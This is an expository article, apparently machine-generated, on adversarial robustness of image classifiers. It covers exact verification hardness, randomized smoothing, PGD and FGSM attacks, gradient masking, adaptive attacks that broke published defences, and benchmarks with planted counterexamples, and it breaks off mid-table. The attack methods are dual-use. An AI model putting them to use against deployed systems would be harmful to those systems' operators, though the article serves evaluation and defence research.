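# Certified robustness for randomly smoothed classifiers, and why exact robustness guarantees are computationally intractable

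## Adversarial examples, certificates and the meaning of "exact"

A classifier is adversarially robust if its answer stays the same when someone slightly alters its input. Most neural networks are not robust. An attacker can usually take a photograph that a network classifies correctly and make the network misclassify it with a change too small for a person to see. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), some 9,000 papers on the problem have produced no satisfactory long-term defence.

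Certifying a classifier's robustness at an input means proving that no alteration up to a stated size changes the label. For ordinary neural networks, doing this exactly is computationally intractable in the worst case, assuming P ≠ NP. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier, built by adding random noise to the original's input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the first tight robustness guarantee for randomized smoothing.

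### Classifiers, margins and perturbation balls

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes a score for each class. Its label for x is the class with the highest score. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) breaks ties in favor of the lowest-numbered class, so that every input has exactly one label.

For an input x₀ with label y, the margin function at any input x is the score of y minus the highest score among the other classes. If the scores at x₀ are 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "lorry", the margin there is 0.5. The classifier labels an input "cat" when the margin is positive and assigns another class when it is negative. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign gives the label.

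A claim of robustness means little without a norm and a radius. Together they define the perturbation ball around an input x₀, which is the set of all inputs within that radius of x₀ under that norm. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen and colleagues note that an l2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the whole range), 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an l∞ ball allows every pixel to change at once, each by up to the radius. The l0 norm is the number of coordinates that have changed, regardless of how much.

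An adversarial example is an input inside the ball whose label differs from the label of x₀. An attack is a procedure that searches for one, and a certificate is a proof that the ball contains none. The two correspond to opposite statements:

- Attack: there is an x in the ball whose label is not y.
- Certificate: every x in the ball has label y.

A ball around an input either contains an adversarial example or it doesn't, and the two claims need different evidence. A single adversarial example proves the first, and anyone can check it by running the classifier on that point. Testing finitely many points can't prove the second, because the ball contains infinitely many others. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) draws the same contrast between a witness, which is enough for the answer "unsafe", and a universal inequality, which the answer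 "safe" requires.

Both statements concern the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) frames verification as finding this minimum, and the ball is robust if the minimum is positive. The margin at any point an attack tries is an upper bound on the minimum, while a certification method gives a lower bound. Suppose the best attack so far has found a point with margin 0.3, and the best available proof shows only that the margin never drops below −0.2. Nobody yet knows whether the ball is robust, but a better attack or a better proof could settle it.

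### Sufficient certificates and exact ones

A certificate proves that the label is constant throughout a ball, so it is always sufficient for robustness. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) calls a certificate "exact" only if it is also necessary. An exact method certifies a ball if and only if the ball has no adversarial example. A conservative method may decline to certify a robust ball, so its refusal does not show whether an adversarial example exists.

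A program that attempts this is called a verifier. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), a verifier returns one of three results: robustness proved, adversarial example found, or inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a ball that contains an adversarial example. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns one of the first two results. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "inconclusive" is sound. Exactness requires both properties, and the computational difficulty comes from achieving them together.

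Papers define "complete" differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it certifies every robust ball, and put no condition on what it does with other balls. Under that definition, an ordinary attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is a complete verifier, because a robust ball contains none, but it is unsound. The stricter definition, which requires either a proof of robustness or an actual adversarial example, excludes such an attack.

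The same paper raises the more practical worry that proofs usually treat the network as a mathematical function of real numbers, whereas a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. With double-precision numbers and downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. So even an exact certificate is exact only for the ideal function, and extending it to the deployed program takes further work.

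### The easy case: a linear classifier

For one family of classifiers the exact certificate is a line of school algebra. A linear classifier with two classes computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The label is the sign of the score. The inputs with score zero form a flat boundary, and the exact l2 radius at x is the distance to it:

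|w·x + b| / ||w||

where ||w|| is the l2 length of w.

For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and the length of w is 5, so the radius is 8/5 = 1.6. Moving x by δ changes the score by w·δ, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds in size by ||w|| times ||δ||. A shift shorter than 1.6 therefore changes the score by less than 8, which is too little to reverse the sign, so the certificate is sound. Moving x 1.6 units in the direction opposite to w gives (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero, and moving any further flips the label. No larger radius is valid, so the certificate is also exact.

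A method that certified only radius 1.0 at this point would be correct but conservative. The exact radius also depends on the norm. Under l∞, an attacker can change both coordinates by the full radius at once, so the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, and the radius is 8/7, or about 1.14.

### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes z, a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is active when z is positive. The final score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. The activation pattern at an input is the list of hidden units that are active there.

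Two hidden units are enough to show what this does. Let the input be a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane, let h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and let the score be g = 1 + h₁ − 2h₂. The label is A when g is positive and B otherwise. Each of the four activation patterns occupies a quarter of the plane, on which g is linear. The last column gives the input with label B nearest to (−1, −1), which has label A.

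| Active units | Piece of the plane | Score g on the piece | Nearest B input to (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 | none |
| h₁ only | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 + x₁ | none |
| h₂ only | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | 1 − 2x₂ | (−1, 0.5), at distance 1.5 |
| both | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | 1 + x₁ − 2x₂ | near (0, 0.5), at just over 1.80 |

The exact l2 radius at (−1, −1) is therefore 1.5. Finding it required looking at the other pieces, because the linear formula for the piece that contains the point gives a constant score, which has no boundary.

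Within each piece, the activation pattern is fixed, so the score is linear and linear inequalities describe the piece. Finding the lowest score on its overlap with an l∞ ball is therefore a linear program, a type of problem with fast algorithms. But a network with k hidden units can have up to 2ᵏ patterns, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 units. Many patterns never occur. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) give an example with six hidden units in which only seven of the 64 conceivable patterns appear. They also prove that counting the pieces exactly is intractable under standard assumptions, even with a single hidden layer. This doesn't show that certification is hard, since a clever algorithm might avoid visiting the pieces one by one, and ruling that out requires complexity theory.

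### P, NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the instance. For robustness, an instance consists of a network with all its weights, an input and a radius. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than nᵏ, where n is the size of the instance and k is fixed.

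NP contains the questions whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

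The class coNP contains the questions whose *no* answers have short proofs. For ReLU networks, "Does this ball contain an adversarial example?" belongs to NP. The short proof of a *yes* answer can be an activation pattern, and Wurm describes how a linear program then completes the check. "Is this ball free of adversarial examples?" is the same question with the answers swapped, so it belongs to coNP.

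A reduction from problem A to problem B quickly translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then also solve A quickly, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if everything in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. CoNP-completeness is defined analogously. Finding adversarial examples for ReLU networks is NP-complete, by a reduction that turns logical formulas into networks, and certifying their absence is coNP-complete. Papers often call verification "NP-complete", which is loose but harmless in discussions of running time, since an algorithm that answers one question also answers its opposite. The distinction does matter for proof length. If every robust ball had a short, easily checked certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most complexity theorists believe they differ. If they do differ,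 some robust balls have no short proof of robustness in any proof system that a computer can check quickly.

The intractability of exact certification depends on P ≠ NP. Researchers generally believe that P and NP differ, but the question remained open as of 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two related algebraic classes, VP and VNP, differ. Many in the field had regarded that result as a precursor, but it does not settle P versus NP. If P equals NP, exact certification of ReLU networks has a polynomial-time algorithm, though possibly one too slow to use. Even if P ≠ NP, as Computational Complexity points out, solvers could still work well on the instances people care about. Hardness in this sense means that no algorithm is fast on every instance, so a particular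 network may still be easy to certify.

### The argument for smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that f is most likely to give to the input x plus random noise, typically Gaussian.

Lee and colleagues motivate smoothed classifiers by the limits of other ways to assess robustness. People usually test robustness by using gradient-based methods to search for an adversarial example, but another technique might succeed where that search fails, which is a reason to want certificates. Exact certificates can be computationally intractable, however, and the guarantees that scale to realistic networks have remained "somewhat conservative". For smoothed classifiers, a strong guarantee follows from the noise level and how clearly the top label leads under noise.

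Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists, however much attacks improve. This matters especially for discrete inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 80 million ways to flip up to three pixels, and the count grows exponentially with the number of flips. A verifier that can only query the classifier has to try them all to rule out an adversarial example.

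The claim that exact robustness guarantees are intractable assumes P ≠ NP and concerns the worst case, but practical experience as of 2019 was consistent with it. Cohen and colleagues reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and that networks of that size could be verified only if they had been trained in a way that limited what they could express.

The complaint about conservative methods is the least certain part. Lee and colleagues concede that the lack of useful certificates on large problems does not necessarily mean the bounds are too loose. Large networks may be hard to make robust, in which case even an exact verifier could certify little.

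Smoothing's guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier and leaves the base classifier f as vulnerable as it was. Cohen and colleagues show that when f is linear and has two classes, the smoothed classifier is f itself, and their bound equals the exact radius |w·x + b| / ||w||. For a neural network, the two classifiers generally disagree on some inputs.

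## Gradient-based search and why its failure proves nothing

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label y, and computes its gradient ∇L, which lists how fast the loss changes with each input coordinate. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to y. Computing one gradient takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, and it gives the direction in which to change every pixel at once.

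### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. For an l∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, it tries only the point

x = x₀ + ε · sign(∇L(x₀))

where sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel moves by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss. Against a linear classifier no l∞ attack can do better, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a ReLU network, the gradient at x₀ describes only the linear piece that contains x₀.

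Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. For an l∞ ball, the projection clips each coordinate. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and the radius is 0.10, a step that takes it to 0.63 ends at 0.60. For an l2 ball, the projection shrinks the whole displacement to length ε. Attackers usually run the search several times from different random points in the ball, in case one run gets stuck.

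The extra steps matter. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a network trained only against single-step attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 84.89% of unaltered test images, but its accuracy fell to 0.00% against a suite of iterative attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

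Restarts also matter, as the two-unit network from the previous section shows. Its score is g = 1 + max(0, x₁) − 2·max(0, x₂), and its label is A when g is positive. At (−1, −1) both units are inactive, so the score is constant nearby, the gradient is zero, and neither FGSM nor PGD moves if it starts there. In the l∞ ball of radius 1.6 around that point, each coordinate runs from −2.6 to 0.6. About 19% of random starts have x₂ above zero, where following the gradient raises x₂ past 0.5 and flips the label to B. Twenty random restarts all miss the adversarial example less than 2% of the time.

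### What a failed search leaves open

A PGD run that finds an adversarial example refutes robustness. If PGD finds nothing, the tester learns only that these runs, with this loss, step size and set of starting points, ended at correctly classified inputs.

The same limit applies to whole test sets. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose perturbation ball contains no adversarial example. Testers usually can't measure this, so they report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Any adversarial examples the attack finds are real, but it may miss others, so the reported figure can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it.

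A search can fail even when the gradient is accurate, because the loss it maximises is only a proxy for misclassification. Suppose a three-class classifier gives the correct class probability 0.40 at one input and each of the others 0.30. The label is right, and the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.40, or about 0.92. At a second input, the correct class has probability 0.45 and the others have 0.50 and 0.05. The label is wrong, but the loss is lower, about 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the first input, which is classified correctly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives theoretical evidence that common attacks overestimate robustness because of this mismatch between the loss and the classification error.

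### A single hidden unit that defeats restarts

It takes very little to build a network on which gradient search is hopeless. Let the input have d coordinates between 0 and 1, let the centre be (1/2, …, 1/2), and let the radius be 1/2 under l∞, so that the ball is the whole cube [0,1]ᵈ. The score is

g(x) = 10 · max(0, x₁ + … + x_d − (d − 0.2)) − 1

and the label changes when g is positive. At the centre the sum is d/2, the unit is inactive, and g is −1. At the corner (1, …, 1) the sum is d, the unit outputs 0.2, and g is 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1. So the corner is an adversarial example.

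The unit is active only where the sum exceeds d − 0.2. Everywhere else in the cube g is exactly −1 and its gradient is exactly zero, so PGD stays wherever it starts. To find the size of the active region, write uᵢ = 1 − xᵢ for the distance of each coordinate from 1. The region is then the set of non-negative u whose sum is below 0.2, a small pyramid in the corner with volume

0.2ᵈ / d!

For d = 10, this volume is about 3 in 10¹⁴, so a billion random restarts have roughly a 3 in 100,000 chance of landing there even once. For d = 20, it is about 4 in 10³³, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates.

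A second network, whose score is −1 everywhere, is perfectly robust. Unless a restart lands on the pyramid, PGD computes the same scores and the same zero gradients on both networks, so a tester cannot use its output to distinguish them.

The network is still easy to analyse, because it has only two activation patterns. When the unit is inactive, g is −1. When it is active, g is a linear function whose maximum over the cube is at the corner. An exact verifier would finish instantly. Even a blind search would do well if it tried corners, since a ten-dimensional cube has only 1,024 of them. But the bad corner can be moved to any other corner by replacing xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ for the right coordinates, and with 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ corners.

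### When the verifier can only ask for labels

The corners of a cube can be written as lists of zeros and ones. Lee and colleagues note that verifying robustness on such binary inputs takes exponentially many queries if the verifier is black-box, meaning it has access to the classifier's labels but not its weights.

Suppose the inputs are n-bit strings, the perturbation ball contains all 2ⁿ of them, and the verifier has queried all but one and got the label "cat" every time. These results fit a robust classifier that labels every input "cat", but they also fit a non-robust one that labels the remaining input "dog". The verifier has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same verdict, and a verdict of "robust" would be wrong for the second classifier. A sound verifier therefore can't certify robustness until it has queried every input in the ball.

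Randomizing the search barely helps. If the "dog" input is equally likely to be any of the 2ⁿ inputs, then q queries find it with probability at most q/2ⁿ. For 100 bits and a trillion queries, that probability is less than 1 in 10¹⁸.

In practice, a tester usually believes that the classifier is smooth and predictable, unlike the one in the proof, but a certificate would have to prove this extra assumption. Reading the weights can provide the missing information, as the one-unit network shows. For ReLU networks in general, the obstacle then becomes computation.

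### Obfuscated gradients

Much of the published work on defences had the same problem as these artificial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine claimed robustness against white-box attackers, who know the network's weights, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on designs that left attackers without a useful gradient to follow, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. The broader term, gradient masking, also covers networks that learn this behaviour in training.

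They described three ways this happens:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Rounding every pixel to one of 16 levels, for instance, gives a derivative of zero almost everywhere.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the input at test time. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next.
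- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans up the image. The gradient is a product of many factors, and a hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to less than 10⁻³⁰.

Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient in each case by replacing the broken step with a smooth approximation, averaging over many random draws, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long loop. Six of the seven defences then failed completely, and the other failed partially. Four of the defences, when used alone, ended with 0% accuracy.

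These defences had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. For example, multiplying all of a network's final scores by 1,000 changes no labels, so every adversarial example remains. But a margin of 0.5 becomes 500, the network's probability for its chosen class rounds to exactly 1 in single-precision arithmetic, and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. More generally, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that masking can make gradient attacks fail without shrinking the space of adversarial perturbations.

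The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. The better-known version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the new attacks did not contradict its published claims. The finding was therefore that some defences worked, but the tests in use could not separate them from the ones that didn't.

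### A checklist, and a defence that passed it

The 2018 paper also listed five warning signs of masking. Each describes a result that should be impossible, or nearly so, if the gradient attack is doing its job:

1. Single-step attacks beat iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
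4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger radius does not raise the attack's success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not appear in every case. Researchers nonetheless began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence's robustness was genuine.

The one-unit network with 100 inputs and a randomly chosen bad corner passes all five checks, yet it is not robust at radius 1/2. At that radius, single-step, iterative and black-box attacks find no adversarial example, nor do 100,000 random samples. As the radius grows without limit, the share of random starts at which the unit is active approaches one half, so an attack with a few restarts succeeds almost every time.

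In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a real defence with this property. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside the network and learns the noise's strength during training. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In one pair, ten-step PGD left the plain network with 50.94% accuracy and the noisy one with 60.60%, so the noise seemed to help. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below the plain network's. The same reversal occurred in all 16 configurations they tried.

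They recommended adding averaged gradients to the checklist, and said that even the longer list might miss some cases. Any such checklist is in a sense bound to be incomplete, because it summarizes the ways attacks have failed in the past.

### AutoAttack and attacks built for one defence

Evaluations were bad partly because researchers chose the settings of the attacks on their own defences. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) removed most of that freedom. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes its four parts: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the standard evaluation of a new defence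 reports its accuracy on unaltered images and under an attack such as AutoAttack.

The gradient-free part is included partly to guard against masking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that because of Square Attack, obfuscated gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results. This argument is reasonable for adversarial training, which the paper studies. As a general rule, it has failed several times since 2024, each time because the defence had a feature that the standard suite did not account for. Finding such failures takes an adaptive attack, one designed around the details of a particular defence.

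A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows the image to a network at several resolutions with random noise, then combines predictions from many of its layers. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted its loss around a test image and found many spikes, caused by the noise and the rule for combining predictions. To test the original evaluation, they rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image had a known adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time. Their own attack, which averaged out the noise and worked around the combining rule, cut the defence's accuracy to about 11%.

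The first version of their attack had its own bug. It ran in stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the end of the previous stage, so the total perturbation reached up to ten times the permitted radius. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but the error shows why someone must check that an adversarial example lies inside the ball before treating it as a refutation of robustness.

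Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then cleans it up with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, before classification. Estimates of its robustness have fallen. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) traces the figures for one such system on CIFAR-10: 70.64% in the original paper, about 46.84% when later researchers used full gradients, and 16.8% once the test controlled the system's randomness. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes the earlier, higher estimates to inaccurate gradients in the testing software and to judging an attack on a single random clean-up. It reports robustness below 17.19%.

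Part of the drop from 70% to 17%, however, comes from a stricter standard rather than from error in the first test. Kassis and colleagues count an image as broken if any one of several clean-ups leads to a wrong label, reasoning that an attacker can often resubmit the same image. That standard is fair for a spam filter, but the original test used a looser one. When Kassis and colleagues took a majority vote over many clean-ups, the defence recovered some robustness against ordinary attacks.

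CLIPure also cleans up the image first, by running a small optimisation on it, and its two versions had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) found that the evaluation had treated the updates inside this optimisation as constants, so the attack was following the gradient of a simpler system. When the gradient was computed through the whole defence, both figures fell to 0.0%. Wesego and Rooshenas call this accidental gradient masking, because it can happen without anyone designing the defence to mislead attacks. They add that the result doesn't prove such defences are hopeless. Their own purifier scores 88.56% in one of their tests, though this is again an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

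An attack can fail even with accurate gradients, as happened with a defence that adds dummy classes. The network gets a second output for each real class, and training steers adversarial examples for "cat" towards "dummy cat", which the system then reports as "cat". The standard attack tries to make any other output beat the true class, so it pushes the input towards the dummy class, which leaves the final label unchanged. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed the objective so that the attack had to beat both the true class and its dummy. Measured robustness on CIFAR-10 dropped from 58.61% to 29.52%. Yu and colleagues write at one point that AutoAttack "certifies" the higher figure, but an attack can't certify robustness.

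Such failures are common. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites a study that broke all thirteen of the defences it examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. It also says that adversarial training has stayed empirically robust, although it reduces accuracy and is weak against kinds of perturbation not used in training. The record of failures is good evidence that a new defence of an unfamiliar kind will probably do worse than its first evaluation suggests. It also shows that people have tried hard to break the surviving defences, but not that those defences are robust.

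### Counterexamples planted on purpose

In all these cases, people learned that the first search had missed an adversarial example only when a second search found one. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a second search by building networks whose adversarial examples they knew in advance.

They started with random inputs of 10 to 75 coordinates, picked a random point near the edge of the perturbation ball around each input, and trained the network towards two conflicting goals. The first was to mislabel the chosen point by only a small margin, because larger margins made the point easier to find. The second was to classify the rest of the ball correctly, using ordinary adversarial training to remove any adversarial example that PGD could reach. Fixing one perturbation tended to undo the fix for an earlier one, so each round of training also reused perturbations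 from up to 300 recent rounds.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD at 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, far more than a normal evaluation uses. They kept only the points that every attack missed, which left 206 of the 260 points planted across 26 networks. In the two networks they examined closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly labelled input, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5. The adversarial regions are therefore very thin, like the pyramid in the corner of the cube, but training produced these.

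The benchmark tests verifiers. Any verifier that certifies one of these balls must have a bug, and the benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. The annual neural network verification competition has since adopted it, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that any claim to have verified one of its instances likely indicates an error. Slivers this thin also raise the rounding problem from the previous section. Under the 2026 rules (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), a counterexample can overturn another verifier's proof only if it holds with no numerical tolerance.

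Adversarial examples can exist where standard attacks miss them, so even a strong attack's failure to find one does not amount to a certificate in practice. The figure of 206 doesn't measure how often ordinary image classifiers contain such points, because Zhou and colleagues trained small networks to hide adversarial examples and threw out the ones that weren't hidden.

### The case for attacking anyway

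People who build defences can reasonably reply that they never needed a proof. An attack gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, and for familiar kinds of defence the bound seems fairly stable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists accuracies for publicly ranked ImageNet classifiers under both 100-step PGD and the stronger AutoAttack suite. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and dropped one of its four attacks, and the reported accuracies rose by only about half a point.

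This shows that these attacks have more or less converged on these networks and that running them for longer would change little, but not that a different kind of attack would give a similar result. The gap between attacks isn't always small. On one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, 50-step PGD gave 51.31% and AutoAttack gave 42.43%.

The stronger argument for gradient-based search is that it needs relatively little computation. A hundred steps of PGD need a hundred gradients, and that number doesn't grow with the number of activation patterns, so the method works on networks far too large for any exact verifier. It is fast enough to run inside training, which made adversarial training possible. Elaborate defences take more computation to attack. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion defence took two high-end graphics processors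 two days. An earlier attempt in the same paper had left accuracy at 69%, although previous researchers had reached 42.15% with half the radius. If the two tests covered the same system and images, the 69% was a failed search, since the larger ball contains the smaller one. Adaptive attacks also take expert time, and the language-model agents that Carlini and colleagues tested in early 2025 could do only part of that work. The best agent broke 21% of the real defence implementations in their collection.

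Attacks and certificates are most informative together. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack breaks 400 of those, and a sound verifier certifies 300 of the remaining 500. Robust accuracy is then between 30% and 50%, with 200 images unresolved. The attack alone would establish only the 50% upper bound.

Upper bounds are also risky for ranking defences, which is what most people use them for. Under AutoAttack, the dummy-class network scores 58.61%, well ahead of the 42.43% for the network above on the same images and at the same radius. The attack built for the dummy-class network lowers its upper bound to 29.52%, so the true order may well be the reverse.

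## Why finding an adversarial example is as hard as 3-SAT

Gradient search fails on the one-unit network with a bad corner, but an exact verifier solves it instantly. If P ≠ NP, however, no exact verifier is fast on every ReLU network. Given a ReLU network with rational weights, an input and a radius, it is NP-complete to decide whether the l∞ ball of that radius around the input contains an adversarial example, even if the network has only one hidden layer.

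The proof shows that the question is in NP and translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, into questions about adversarial examples.

### Membership in NP: guess a pattern, solve a linear program

The short proof that a ball contains an adversarial example is an activation pattern, one bit per hidden unit, together with the name of the class that beats the correct one. A checker who receives the pattern goes through the network and replaces each equation h = max(0, z) with linear constraints:

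- z ≥ 0 and h = z, if the pattern marks the unit as active;
- z ≤ 0 and h = 0, if it marks the unit as inactive.

The ball adds two more linear inequalities for each coordinate, x₀ᵢ − r ≤ xᵢ ≤ x₀ᵢ + r, where r is the radius. The checker then minimises the correct class's score minus the rival's, which is a linear program and takes polynomial time. If the minimum is negative (or zero, when the tie-breaking rule favours the rival), the pattern passes and the minimising input is an adversarial example. Conversely, the activation pattern of any adversarial example passes. So some pattern passes exactly when the ball is not robust.

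A small example is the earlier two-unit network, with score g = 1 + max(0, x₁) − 2·max(0, x₂), on the l∞ ball of radius 1.6 around (−1, −1). For the pattern "second unit only", the checker minimises 1 − 2x₂ subject to x₁ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.6. The minimum is −0.2, so the ball contains an adversarial example. For the pattern "neither unit", the score is always 1, which rules out adversarial examples only in that piece of the ball.

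Someone who doesn't know the right activation pattern may have to try every one. With ten hidden units, that means solving at most 1,024 linear programs per rival class, however many pixels the input has. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLU units.

The adversarial example can itself serve as the proof, checked by running the network, if the number of digits needed to write it is polynomial in the size of the instance. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used the adversarial example this way in *Reluplex*, in the first published proof that verification is NP-complete, but they did not rule out that some network has only adversarial examples that need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out this gap in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* and avoided it by guessing the pattern instead. In *Reachability in Simple Neural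 Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed that if a ball contains any adversarial example, it contains a short one, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one with polynomially many digits.

The pattern argument also predates the work on neural networks. Wurm observes that it is the simplest case of a theorem Sontag proved in 1985 about logical statements built from addition and comparison of real numbers.

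### 3-SAT

A 3-SAT formula has variables X₁, …, Xₙ, each of which can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as X₂ or ¬X₂. A clause joins three literals on different variables with "or", and the formula joins m clauses with "and". For example, the formula

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₄)

has two clauses, and any assignment with X₂ true satisfies both. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, a reduction from it to adversarial examples makes the search for them NP-hard as well.

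### Turning a formula into a network

Several such reductions exist. Soltanalian designed an especially clean one, as a step towards showing that random noise in the weights does not remove the hardness. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The value ℓ of a literal is xᵢ if the literal is Xᵢ, and 1 − xᵢ if it is ¬Xᵢ. A clause whose literals have values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ gets four hidden units. Three are literal units,

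hⱼ = max(0, ℓⱼ − 1/2), each with output weight 2/3,

and the fourth is an overflow unit,

r = max(0, (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − 1/3), with output weight −1.

The network's output g(x) is the sum over all clauses of (2/3)(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − r. When every input is 0 or 1, the contribution of a clause depends only on how many of its literals are true:

| True literals in the clause | From the literal units | From the overflow unit | Total |
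|---|---|---|---|
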